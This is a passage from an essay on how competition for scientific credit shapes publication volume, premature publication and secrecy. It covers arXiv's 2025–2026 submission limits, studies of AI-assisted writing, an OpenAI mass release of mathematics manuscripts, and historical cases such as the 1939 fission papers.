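Conferences can recruit reviewers from among the authors, so they can cope with growth that comes from more people writing papers. They cope less well when each person writes more. If 1,000 people each submit one paper of their own and every paper needs four reviews, each person has to write four reviews, or eight if everyone submits two papers.

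### Credit for a discovery and credit for a paper

The flood argument depends on researchers being rewarded for each paper or claim. The priority rule is slightly different because it rewards discoveries, and an author who splits one discovery into three papers still gets credit for being first only once.

Races produce some extra papers, since the losing teams usually publish too. But in Hill and Stein's study of structural biology, only about 5% of projects were involved in races. Even if every losing team had given up, the field would have had only about 2.5% fewer papers. Races may be more common in AI, but they would have to be far more common to double a repository's submissions.

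Employers and governments often do count papers. Under American immigration rules, for example, a scientist seeking a green card for "extraordinary ability" usually has to meet three of ten criteria, and one of them is having written scholarly articles. (Another is having judged other people's work, so reviewing counts as well.)

Australia provides some evidence that counting publications affects output. In the 1990s, its government began to tie part of universities' funding to how much they published. The bibliometrician Linda Butler found in 2003 that output then rose, most of all in lower-impact journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and found that the citation impact of Australian research had improved. Butler and van den Besselaar's team disagreed about quality, but neither analysis suggests the policy reduced the number of papers.

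### What changed when scientists adopted language models

The argument also depends on AI reducing the work needed to produce a paper. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequencies that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers.

The best evidence on output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology repository bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN. To identify AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

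The study counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed those signs, and compared each adopter's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who hadn't adopted. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN. The gain was largest for people likely to find English hard to write. On arXiv it was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

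Kusumegi and colleagues say that their design can't establish cause. One reason is that an author having a productive year gives the detector more chances to flag a paper. If it wrongly flagged 5% of abstracts, someone with two papers would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly labeled an "adopter", and someone with ten papers about 40%. The comparison accounts for people who are always prolific, but not fully for temporary bursts of work.

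Even if the estimate is entirely causal, it is too small to explain arXiv's recent growth. At the earlier rate of 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. Adding 36.2% to every author's output brings that to about 33,700, still well short of the 40,363 it received. The rest of the increase may come from new authors or from the much better models released since June 2024. The study also excluded the core AI fields, to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research, so it can't explain the sixfold growth in cs.AI.

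The last step of the argument is that output has risen faster than knowledge. Kusumegi and colleagues tested part of this by checking which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in one if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for the ICLR 2024 submissions showed the same reversal.

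This finding means that editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, but it does not show that quality has fallen. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations, which would strengthen the Matthew effect. But adopters also cited slightly newer and less-cited work than before, which spreads credit more widely.

A flood can also make good papers harder to notice. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers and reported in 2021 that when a field publishes more in a year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become widely cited. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with readers not having time to keep up.

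### Three explanations for the growth

People often run together the race to be first, the counting of papers and the falling cost of text. Each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it should produce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The race to be first | Similar papers posted days apart, and thin first versions that authors expand later | Well-documented cases, but no count across arXiv |
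| Counting papers | Single studies split into several papers, and jumps in output when the counting rules change | arXiv reports more split studies, and Australia's output rose |
| Cheap text | Growth across many fields after better models appear, largest among people who found writing hard | arXiv's categories outside AI doubled, and Kusumegi and colleagues found larger gains for Asian authors |

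Papers have become easier to write, which best explains why the flood came when it did. Scientists wanted credit just as much in 2016, when submissions were growing slowly. Easier writing also explains why computer science authors began sending arXiv hundreds of review articles a month. A review summarizes other people's results, so it can't establish priority for a discovery, but it can still attract citations and lengthen a CV.

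Judging researchers by how many papers they publish probably explains why people use easily produced text to write more papers instead of finishing the same number sooner. Someone racing a rival needs one paper quickly rather than many weak ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

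The race to be first is the weakest of the three explanations for the total. It could still account for some of the extra growth in cs.AI, where there are many rivals and results go out of date quickly. Testing this would require counting the new papers that closely resemble another posted within the same few weeks. But groups using the same AI model could also produce such pairs without racing, as the two groups of cryptographers did.

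### How arXiv has responded

arXiv began with the papers that were easiest to produce. In October 2025 it started requiring computer science authors to show that a review article or position paper (an argument for an opinion) had already passed peer review. It described many of the reviews it was getting as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an existing policy, since it had never officially promised to take such papers.

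Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author, and an academic email address is no longer enough. This makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it also hinders capable outsiders who don't know anybody in the field.

In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, arXiv may ask the author to submit only peer-reviewed work at first, typically for three papers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

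Research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Checking references looks manageable, since software can compare them against a database. But the rule catches careless authors, and someone who deletes the fake references from a paper with no substance will pass. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI systems improve and users adapt.

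The broadest restriction took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person may now make at most two submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at once, in any category. The limit on active submissions dates from 2024. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because moderators had to read them. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Avasthi (2026), an open-science advocate, objects that arXiv blames a few authors and then restricts everyone. The limit affects a laboratory with three papers to post after two years of work, and a student posting thesis chapters. Each paper counts only against the limit of the person who submits it, so a paper mill can rotate submitters, and ten of them could still submit 20 papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rotate submitters too.

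The loophole makes the limit less restrictive for honest teams, because a professor with six students can have each of them submit a paper. The limit mostly affects people who work alone, including the prolific submitters Dietterich described. It should reduce their submissions, at least until they find co-authors willing to submit papers for them.

Avasthi's deeper objection to arXiv's complaint about "thin" papers is that preprints exist so that scientists can share small or unfinished results that journals would refuse, such as a failed experiment. arXiv now wants complete, polished work. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) similarly points out that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality. Avasthi would prefer more checking by software and faster treatment for papers that link to their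 data, code and records of AI use. This seems better in the long term than a fixed quota, but somebody has to build and test the software first.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put hundreds of AI-generated solutions on GitHub, following reports earlier that month that it planned to do so. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

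AI cut the cost of finding a theorem as well as the cost of writing it up. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI released ten results that August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total of roughly $2,000 for finding all ten solutions, or about $200 each.

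The October manuscripts don't fit the claim that a flood consists of worthless papers. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to rule out. If most of the manuscripts are right, they added a great deal to knowledge that day.

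Mathematicians still couldn't assess all the manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after it withdrew three. At two weeks each, checking the other 419 would take one specialist about 16 years. Some manuscripts also depend on others. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, so a referee has to check all three papers before trusting the proof.

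Lean can greatly reduce this work. The manuscript for the zeta result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result is nine lines and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can quickly confirm that it expresses the intended claim. But Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems. OpenAI had released its prompts for only ten results.

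A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes this use of AI, called the release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

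Publishing had a clear benefit, however, because anyone working on one of the 372 problems would have wasted time without knowing that a solution existed. OpenAI could have provided most of that benefit by listing the solved problems immediately and releasing the proofs field by field, as specialists became available to read them. The list would have given it less secure priority than the proofs did. OpenAI attached citation details to every manuscript, so it evidently wanted credit, but that doesn't show that it released everything together to get credit.

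### Rationing a public record of dates

arXiv's limit also affects priority, because researchers use the repository to date their claims. Suppose Lena, who works alone, submits papers on 3 and 9 November and finishes a third on 10 November. She can't submit it until 1 December. If a rival posts the same result on 20 November, arXiv will show the rival as first.

In structural biology, papers released within a month of each other did equally well, so a three-week wait might do Lena little harm. She would lose more in AI or mathematics if colleagues treated an earlier posting as decisive. A rejection would hurt her more than a delay, because it uses up a slot and leaves her without a public date.

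Moderation can obscure when a paper was submitted, even if arXiv accepts it. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper gets its permanent number when arXiv announces it, and the number can't be back-dated. If Lena submits on 28 October and a moderator holds the paper until 12 November, it will get a November number. The paper's page still shows the October submission date, but a reader who compares only the numbers could get the order of submission wrong.

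Lena can put her third paper on her own site and have the Wayback Machine save a copy, or use a repository with lighter checks, but other researchers are less likely to see it in either place. OpenAI doesn't have that problem, because people will read its work wherever it posts it. At the new arXiv limit of two papers a month, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's October release. But the limit probably isn't why OpenAI chose GitHub, since it had released the August results on its own site before the limit existed.

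Watching what arXiv's most prolific authors do next would help distinguish the three explanations. If they combine their results into fewer, longer papers, they were probably splitting studies to raise their counts. If they post the surplus papers elsewhere on the day they finish them, they probably care about the date. If they drop the surplus papers, the work may not have been worth much to them.

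## Whether fear of being scooped causes premature publication

An author who hurries to establish priority may release work before it is ready. Publication is premature if it comes before the authors have done the checking, writing or attribution they themselves think the work needs. This definition doesn't depend on whether the work turns out to be wrong, since a careful team can publish a mistake it had no reason to suspect and a rushed team can happen to be right.

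The definition also excludes authors who say that the work they share is unfinished. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman split priority into disclosure, when a discovery becomes public, and validation, when other scientists assess its accuracy and importance. A mathematician who posts a proof with a note that she hasn't checked the third lemma has disclosed it without claiming it is sound. If she leaves out the note because a rival may be close, she has published prematurely.

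Outsiders seldom know whether authors thought a paper needed more work, unless the authors admit to rushing it, as Buckmaster did when he apologized for his and Alpöge's write-up.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows why a sensible author might publish too soon. Its numbers are only an illustration. After *t* weeks of work, a paper's quality is 1 − e^(−*kt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A rival publishes the same result at a constant rate of λ per week. An author who is first gets credit equal to the paper's quality, and a scooped author keeps a share *s* of that. The expected credit from publishing at week *t* is

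(1 − e^(−*kt*)) × [*s* + (1 − *s*)e^(−λ*t*)],

where e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the rival hasn't published yet.

If a scooped author gets nothing, *s* is 0. The author should then stop when the gain in quality from a little more work no longer outweighs the extra risk of losing everything. Quality at that point is *k*/(*k* + λ). The table uses *k* = 0.1.

| Rival's weekly rate (λ) | Share kept if scooped (*s*) | Best time to publish | Quality |
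|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | About 18 weeks | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0 | About 7 weeks | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | About 24 weeks | 0.91 |

The last row overstates the effect of sharing credit, because the risk of being scooped is this author's only reason not to wait. If credit also loses 1% of its value with each week of delay, the same author publishes after about 14 weeks, at a quality of 0.75.

That version also shows how much an exaggerated fear of being scooped could affect timing and quality. Hill and Stein measured a 21% citation penalty in structural biology, but scientists expected 59%. These penalties correspond to keeping 0.79 and 0.41 of the credit. Facing the faster rival, an author who expected a 21% penalty would wait about 22 weeks and reach a quality of 0.89, while one who expected 59% would wait about 13 weeks and reach 0.72.

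When *s* is 0, quality depends only on the ratio of *k* to λ. If AI tools let everyone find and develop results twice as fast, authors would publish in half the time at the same quality. Quality would fall if the tools helped rivals find results more than they helped authors check them.

In a real race, the rival is also deciding when to publish. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model two researchers who each have a breakthrough in private and choose how long to let it mature. They find that becoming better at discovering ideas and becoming better at developing them have contrasting effects. When the researchers in their model differ in ability, the one who discovers ideas faster also lets them mature longer. A likely reason is that a slower rival is less of a threat.

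Scientists may also rush without calculating anything, because they copy habits that have worked for others. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates a community in which successful research habits spread and scientists compete to be first with a statistically significant result. An earlier summary of the model, *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2019), explains that a larger sample makes a study more powerful but takes time, which raises the risk of being scooped. In the simulation, rewarding priority led to smaller samples and less reliable findings.

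The harm was smaller when each study took more work to set up. Someone who has spent six months preparing an experiment gains less by saving a week of data collection. AI tools are making many small studies easier to start, which under this model should make the problem worse, although training a very large AI system still takes a lot of preparation.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested whether competition led 260 students to gather less information before guessing. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles and could uncover one per second before guessing whether the grid had more yellow or blue tiles. Correct guesses earned a point and wrong ones lost a point. Some students also played against the record of an earlier student, and earned nothing if that student had already guessed correctly.

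In an experiment by Tiokhin and Derex, students with a rival uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than those without one, and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could have beaten the rival by working faster instead of looking at less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that competition made them work faster. But a wrong guess cost students only 15 cents, whereas a scientist who publishes a mistake may lose their reputation.

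### Protein structures solved in a hurry

The best evidence on working scientists again comes from the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) could measure how well a team had solved a protein's structure separately from how important the protein was. Their quality score combined the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the finished model fitted data the team had set aside, and how many of the protein's bond angles were implausible.

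They then used facts known before anyone solved a protein's structure, such as whether the protein came from humans and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how much attention it would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted attention were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th, from a base of about 6%. Teams also finished the high-attention structures about two and a half months sooner, and these structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, enough to put an average structure in about the bottom quarter.

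When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, in case interesting proteins are harder to solve, the quality gap shrank by only about 10%. Most of the gap also remained when they compared structures produced under the same laboratory head.

They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of those from other laboratories. The two kinds of team did about equally well on the least interesting proteins, but the other laboratories did clearly worse on the most interesting ones.

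Even in the structural genomics groups, quality was somewhat lower for more interesting proteins. After subtracting that decline, competition is estimated to lower quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein think this estimate is conservative, since the genomics groups may care a little about priority too. But it could be too high if interesting proteins were harder to work on in ways that affected ordinary laboratories more. This is possible because the genomics groups tended to choose smaller and simpler proteins.

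After adjusting for size, structures that were in a race were no worse than the others, which seems to count against Hill and Stein's explanation. They reply that recorded races are a poor measure of what scientists feared while they were working. This is plausible, because most teams can't tell whether they have a rival. In their survey, structural biologists put the chance of a competitor at 57% for a project headed for a mid-ranking journal and 72% for one headed for a top journal. Only about 6% to 10% of the proteins in the data were in a race, although that figure counts only races in which both teams nearly finished.

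In their survey, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six, though the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Some of the time saved may therefore come from working harder, unless people were reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

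Rushed structures can be less useful in practice. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures weren't detailed enough to meet a common standard for designing drugs. Later teams eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower figure is safer because the upper one counts every repeated structure, even if it was no better than the first.

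### How far this applies to AI

Hill and Stein repeated the survey in other fields, from ecology to optics, and scientists in all of them said they would finish sooner if they had a rival. In most fields they also planned fewer checks. But Hill and Stein didn't include computer science or mathematics, and only about 8% of the scientists they contacted replied.

Their model suggests that rushing in other fields depends on whether researchers agree on which problems are important, lose something substantial by finishing second, and can steadily improve their work by spending more time on it. Much of AI research fits, since everyone can see the leading benchmarks and lists of open problems, and an extra week lets a team repeat its training runs or compare its method more fairly with an older one. The model fits less well when a paper depends on a single clever idea that another month wouldn't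 improve. It is also unclear how much a scooped AI team loses.

AI researchers can post a first version of a paper to establish priority and improve it later, whereas structural biologists would have to grow new crystals to improve theirs. Being able to revise should make early posting less harmful, but a paper gets most of its attention in the first few days, so authors have less reason to finish the work once they have established priority.

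Conference deadlines also cause teams to rush, even teams without a rival. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) suggests other possible reasons for weak papers, including the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attention and citation counts. A rushed AI paper is therefore not good evidence, by itself, that its authors feared being scooped.

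Proof checkers limit the damage in mathematics, although a theorem that Lean has accepted can still come with an unreadable proof and missing citations.

### Goldberg and LeCun on flag-planting

AI researchers argued publicly about rushed papers in June 2017, after a group at the Montreal institute MILA posted "Adversarial Generation of Natural Language", a paper on generating text with GANs, on arXiv. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) describes how Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, attacked the paper in a 3,500-word post. He accused the group of overselling and of flag-planting, or publishing mainly to claim an idea.

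Goldberg complained that the title claimed a whole topic, while the experiments covered short sequences with small vocabularies. Some of the test sentences weren't grammatical. He thought the paper mattered because MILA's reputation would make people take it seriously, and everyone who later worked on generating text this way would have to cite it. He compared such papers to patent trolling, which abuses a system that is reasonable overall.

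LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that communities need time to develop a common language and adopt the best of each other's methods. He also defended arXiv, calling it "simply much more efficient than the traditional model of publication".

LeCun was defending the right to post before review, but a narrower title would have answered much of Goldberg's objection without delaying the paper. Peer review might not have helped, since Reiter argued in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (2017) that papers on the subject in leading venues also had major problems. François Chollet, a Google researcher, blamed "poor incentives" for half-baked papers that people post to be first.

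Goldberg is right that a broad title can attract citations that the experiments don't justify. But his post doesn't show that the Montreal group published prematurely, since its members may have thought the paper was finished.

### Recent AI results that needed correcting

In May 2025, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu examined several popular new papers on training language models to reason, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. To show that a training method works, researchers have to compare the model's scores before and after training. Chandak and his colleagues found that many of the "before" scores were lower than other published measurements of the same models, which made the improvements look larger than they were. Some trained models scored below a correct measurement of the untrained model.

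These papers came from a crowded topic and left out a fairly easy check, as one would expect if the authors were racing to publish. But a team with plenty of time can also set up a test badly, so the errors don't show that fear of being scooped was the cause.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is also hard to classify. OpenAI corrected or withdrew only about 2% of the manuscripts within days, but the true error rate could be higher because few specialists had read the rest. Whether releasing unverified manuscripts was premature depends on how much checking OpenAI itself thought they needed and how clearly it told readers which ones it hadn't checked.

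### Whether readers can do the checking

LeCun's defence of arXiv suggests an objection to worrying about premature publication. If authors release work early, thousands of readers can look for errors and may find them sooner than the authors would have.

Getting feedback is a good reason to post early when readers know something the authors don't. A machine learning team could spend months polishing a paper on language and miss a problem that a linguist would see in an hour. But feedback is a poor reason to skip checks that the authors could easily do. Suppose an author would need two more days to find a bug. If she posts the paper anyway and 50 other groups each lose a day to the bug, she has saved two days while the other groups have lost 50 in total.

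How easily others can repair the work also matters. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had released it a year earlier with half as many species, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Improving a poor protein structure, by contrast, usually means redoing the experiment. In AI, others may be able to correct a wrong reference or a small gap in a proof without redoing the rest of the work, but a mistake in an expensive training run is more likely to require repeating the run.

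Finding an error doesn't guarantee a prompt correction either, as RaBitQ's inventors learned from their dispute over TurboQuant. In mid-2025, machine-learning conferences also had no official way to publish critiques of papers they had accepted.

Readers can get nearly all the benefits of early release if authors clearly label what they haven't checked. Experts can then examine the weak points, and everyone else knows not to build on them yet. Authors may resist because confident papers attract more attention, so readers and reviewers would have to give them some credit for labeling honestly.

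### Giving the runner-up more credit

If a large penalty for coming second makes people rush, reducing the penalty should slow them down. Several journals have tried this with "scoop protection", which amounts to raising *s* in the model.

*The importance of being second* (2018) introduced a *PLOS Biology* policy that gives a scooped team six months from the rival's publication or preprint to submit its own paper. The editors hoped authors would use the time to support and extend the first result. PLOS's *Complementary Research* describes the current version, which covers rival papers that appear after a team submits or up to six months before. The journal can extend the six months if the team posted a preprint of the same manuscript in that time. The biology journal *eLife* also promises not to penalize a paper because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier. *Beyond scoops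 to best practices* explains that *eLife* also encourages preprints, so that results still become public quickly.

Such policies could raise *s* considerably, because most of the citation penalty in structural biology came from scooped papers appearing in less prominent journals. But an author can't be sure that a journal with such a policy will accept the paper, and prize committees and employers may still favour whoever was first.

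PLOS says its editors found the scooped studies thorough and of high quality, and it extended the policy to its other journals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone slowed down, because the teams that lost races may already have been the more careful ones. A better test would compare how long teams worked on their structures before and after the journals they usually publish in adopted scoop protection. The Protein Data Bank records the dates needed for this comparison.

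In Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, Tiokhin says that scoop protection reduces the temptation to rush but is "no panacea". A scientist who no longer fears being scooped may still publish small, weak studies if employers judge scientists by how many papers they publish.

Some fields seem to need less protection against being scooped. In *Today in "AMO Physics Is Way More Pleasant Than Biology"*, Orzel says that coming second does little harm in cold-atom physics, where two or three groups often publish essentially the same result in leading journals within a few months. The AI conferences' rules on concurrent work give authors similar protection, but the window at NeurIPS and ICML is only about two months. A team scooped by a preprint outside that window still has a reason to rush its next project.

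Structural biologists once had stronger protection. Early in the field's history, a scientist could announce that she had crystallized a protein, and others would usually leave her to work out its structure. Hill and Stein think such a rule can work well when the uncertain part of a project comes first and the rest only takes patience. But the rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on. AI researchers would find it even harder to reserve a problem by announcing progress, since a rumour of a solution was enough to get OpenAI working on Navier–Stokes.

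## Whether competition for credit causes secrecy

Strategic secrecy means withholding work to keep a lead over rivals, as when a structural biologist tells nobody which protein she is working on. The lead may bring credit, customers or a military advantage. Commercial secrecy protects income, as when a company hides its costs or a manufacturing process. Precautionary secrecy means withholding work because publishing it could help cause harm.

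Motives for secrecy overlap. An AI company that hides a training method keeps its lead and protects its sales, and it may also believe the method is dangerous. Knowing whom the company would be willing to tell can help separate these motives. A company with purely strategic motives can tell anyone discreet except a rival, whereas one that fears harm may tell a rival it trusts to be careful. The priority rule can cause only the strategic secrecy that is meant to win credit.

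### When it pays to hide half a result

The priority rule seems to encourage openness, because scientists get no credit for results they don't publish. But a scientist who publishes a partial result gives up a head start over rivals on the rest of the problem. Strevens argued that the rule therefore makes scientists secretive before a discovery and open after it, so they would need something like a contract to get them to share early work. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replied that scientists can often claim enough credit for intermediate results to make sharing worthwhile without a contract.

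Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, uses the laser to illustrate the choice of whether to publish early. In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out the principle of a laser but hadn't built one. They published the theory and applied for a patent. A few months later Gordon Gould filed a similar application, which the patent office refused because Schawlow and Townes had filed first. But their paper set off a race among American laboratories and helped their competitors, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960. Publishing early doesn't look like a mistake in hindsight, since Townes shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics and Maiman never won one.

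Suppose two equally good teams are working on a project with two steps, each worth 1 unit of credit, and Team A finishes the first step before Team B. If A publishes, it gets 1 unit and has an even chance of winning the second, so it expects 1.5 units in total. If A hides the result, it has an even chance of finishing the second step before B finishes the first, which would earn it 2 units. Otherwise, B catches up and gets the credit for publishing the first step, and A has an even chance at the second. Hiding is worth 1.25 units on average, so A should publish.

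If the second step is worth 3 units instead, publishing is worth 2.5 and hiding 2.75, so A should hide. Hiding is better when the second step is worth more than about twice as much as the first. Boyer proved that the exact ratio is (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of completing a step in a given period. This is close to 2 when research is hard. With equal rewards, hiding is also better if the second step is more than about twice as easy as the first.

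Heesen extended the argument to any number of steps and any number of scientists with different abilities. He multiplied the credit for each step by the speed at which a scientist can complete it. He proved that if this product is never higher for a later step than for an earlier one, scientists who want to maximize their credit will publish every step as soon as they finish it. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, had already shown that universal sharing can be stable under a somewhat looser condition. For a two-step project in which everybody else publishes, their condition gives these break-even points.

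| Who has finished the first step | Hiding pays if the second step is worth more than |
|---|---|
| One of two equal teams | 2 times the first |
| One of five equal teams | 5 times the first |
| A team three times as fast as its only rival | 1.3 times the first |
| A team one third as fast as its only rival | 4 times the first |
| One of two equal teams, when the second step takes a third as long | 0.7 times the first |

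Teams in a crowded field have more reason to publish the first step towards a result, because a rival will probably reach it soon and take the credit. A team far ahead of its rivals has more reason to keep that step secret, since it will probably finish before anyone catches up. AI tools could push either way. They bring more people into a race, which encourages publishing, but they may also make the last step much quicker than the first, which favours secrecy.

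Heesen gives an example like the last row, with each step worth 16 units. Each scientist expects 16 if both share. If only one hides her first step, she expects 17 and the other 15, so both end up hiding and expect 16 again. On these numbers, the project also takes about 19% longer on average, because each may have to repeat work the other has already done.

Both authors suggest giving more credit for early steps. A large prize for the last step concentrates credit there instead, and the million dollars for Navier–Stokes is an extreme case. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result, an obvious step toward the prize, about three weeks before they posted it. But they were rewriting an unreadable proof during those weeks, so the delay doesn't show that they were hiding the result to win the prize.

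These models cover only results that are big enough to publish. Scientists get little credit for raw data, laboratory tricks or failed attempts, and Heesen notes that they share these much less. The models also assume that somebody always finishes the project. In Strevens's model, by contrast, the project can fail and sharing makes success more likely, so scientists can end up worse off if they all keep secrets.

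Surveys suggest that scientists sometimes hide unpublished results to protect credit. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports that 51% of scientists agreed at least somewhat that they should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30% had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in the previous three years. Of those, 67% said that protecting their own ability to publish was a very important reason, and 75% said the same about their students' ability to publish. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure Of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 academics in nine fields and found that most disclosed results before publication in seven of those fields. The same person can do both, for example by giving a talk about one result and withholding another.

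Researchers who keep their work secret to protect their claim to credit usually do so only until they publish. Some of the best-known secrets in science lasted much longer, and the people who kept them had other reasons.

### The fission papers

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, feared that Nazi scientists would build one first. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, raising the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals.

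In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review*, which recorded the date of receipt, and asked it to delay printing them. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with his colleagues. Szilard's allies proposed the same arrangement to European physicists. Authors would submit papers as usual, journals would hold them, and the manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in several countries. The secrecy was precautionary, since the physicists were willing to show their results to their competitors.

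Joliot-Curie refused. His group had already announced the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March, after his colleague Lew Kowarski took the manuscript to the airport to get it to London sooner. He also doubted that the secret could be kept, because news of related American work was already out. The Columbia teams gave up and let their papers appear on 15 April. A week later the Paris group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was too high, but every physicist who read it could see that a chain reaction was likely. Within days, scientists in Germany had alerted their government to the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

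A second attempt, in 1940, worked better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee to review American papers on fission, and journal editors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. In June 1940, just before the system was running properly, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The *Physical Review* received the first paper on plutonium in January 1941 and printed it in 1946 with the original date. McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, who cowrote it with others, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the delay didn't deprive them of credit.

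In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that well-known Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Competition for credit made this secrecy harder to arrange in 1939 because the Paris group wanted to be first. The receipt dates helped remove that obstacle.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

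Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different one for unlocking them. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. The following year Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

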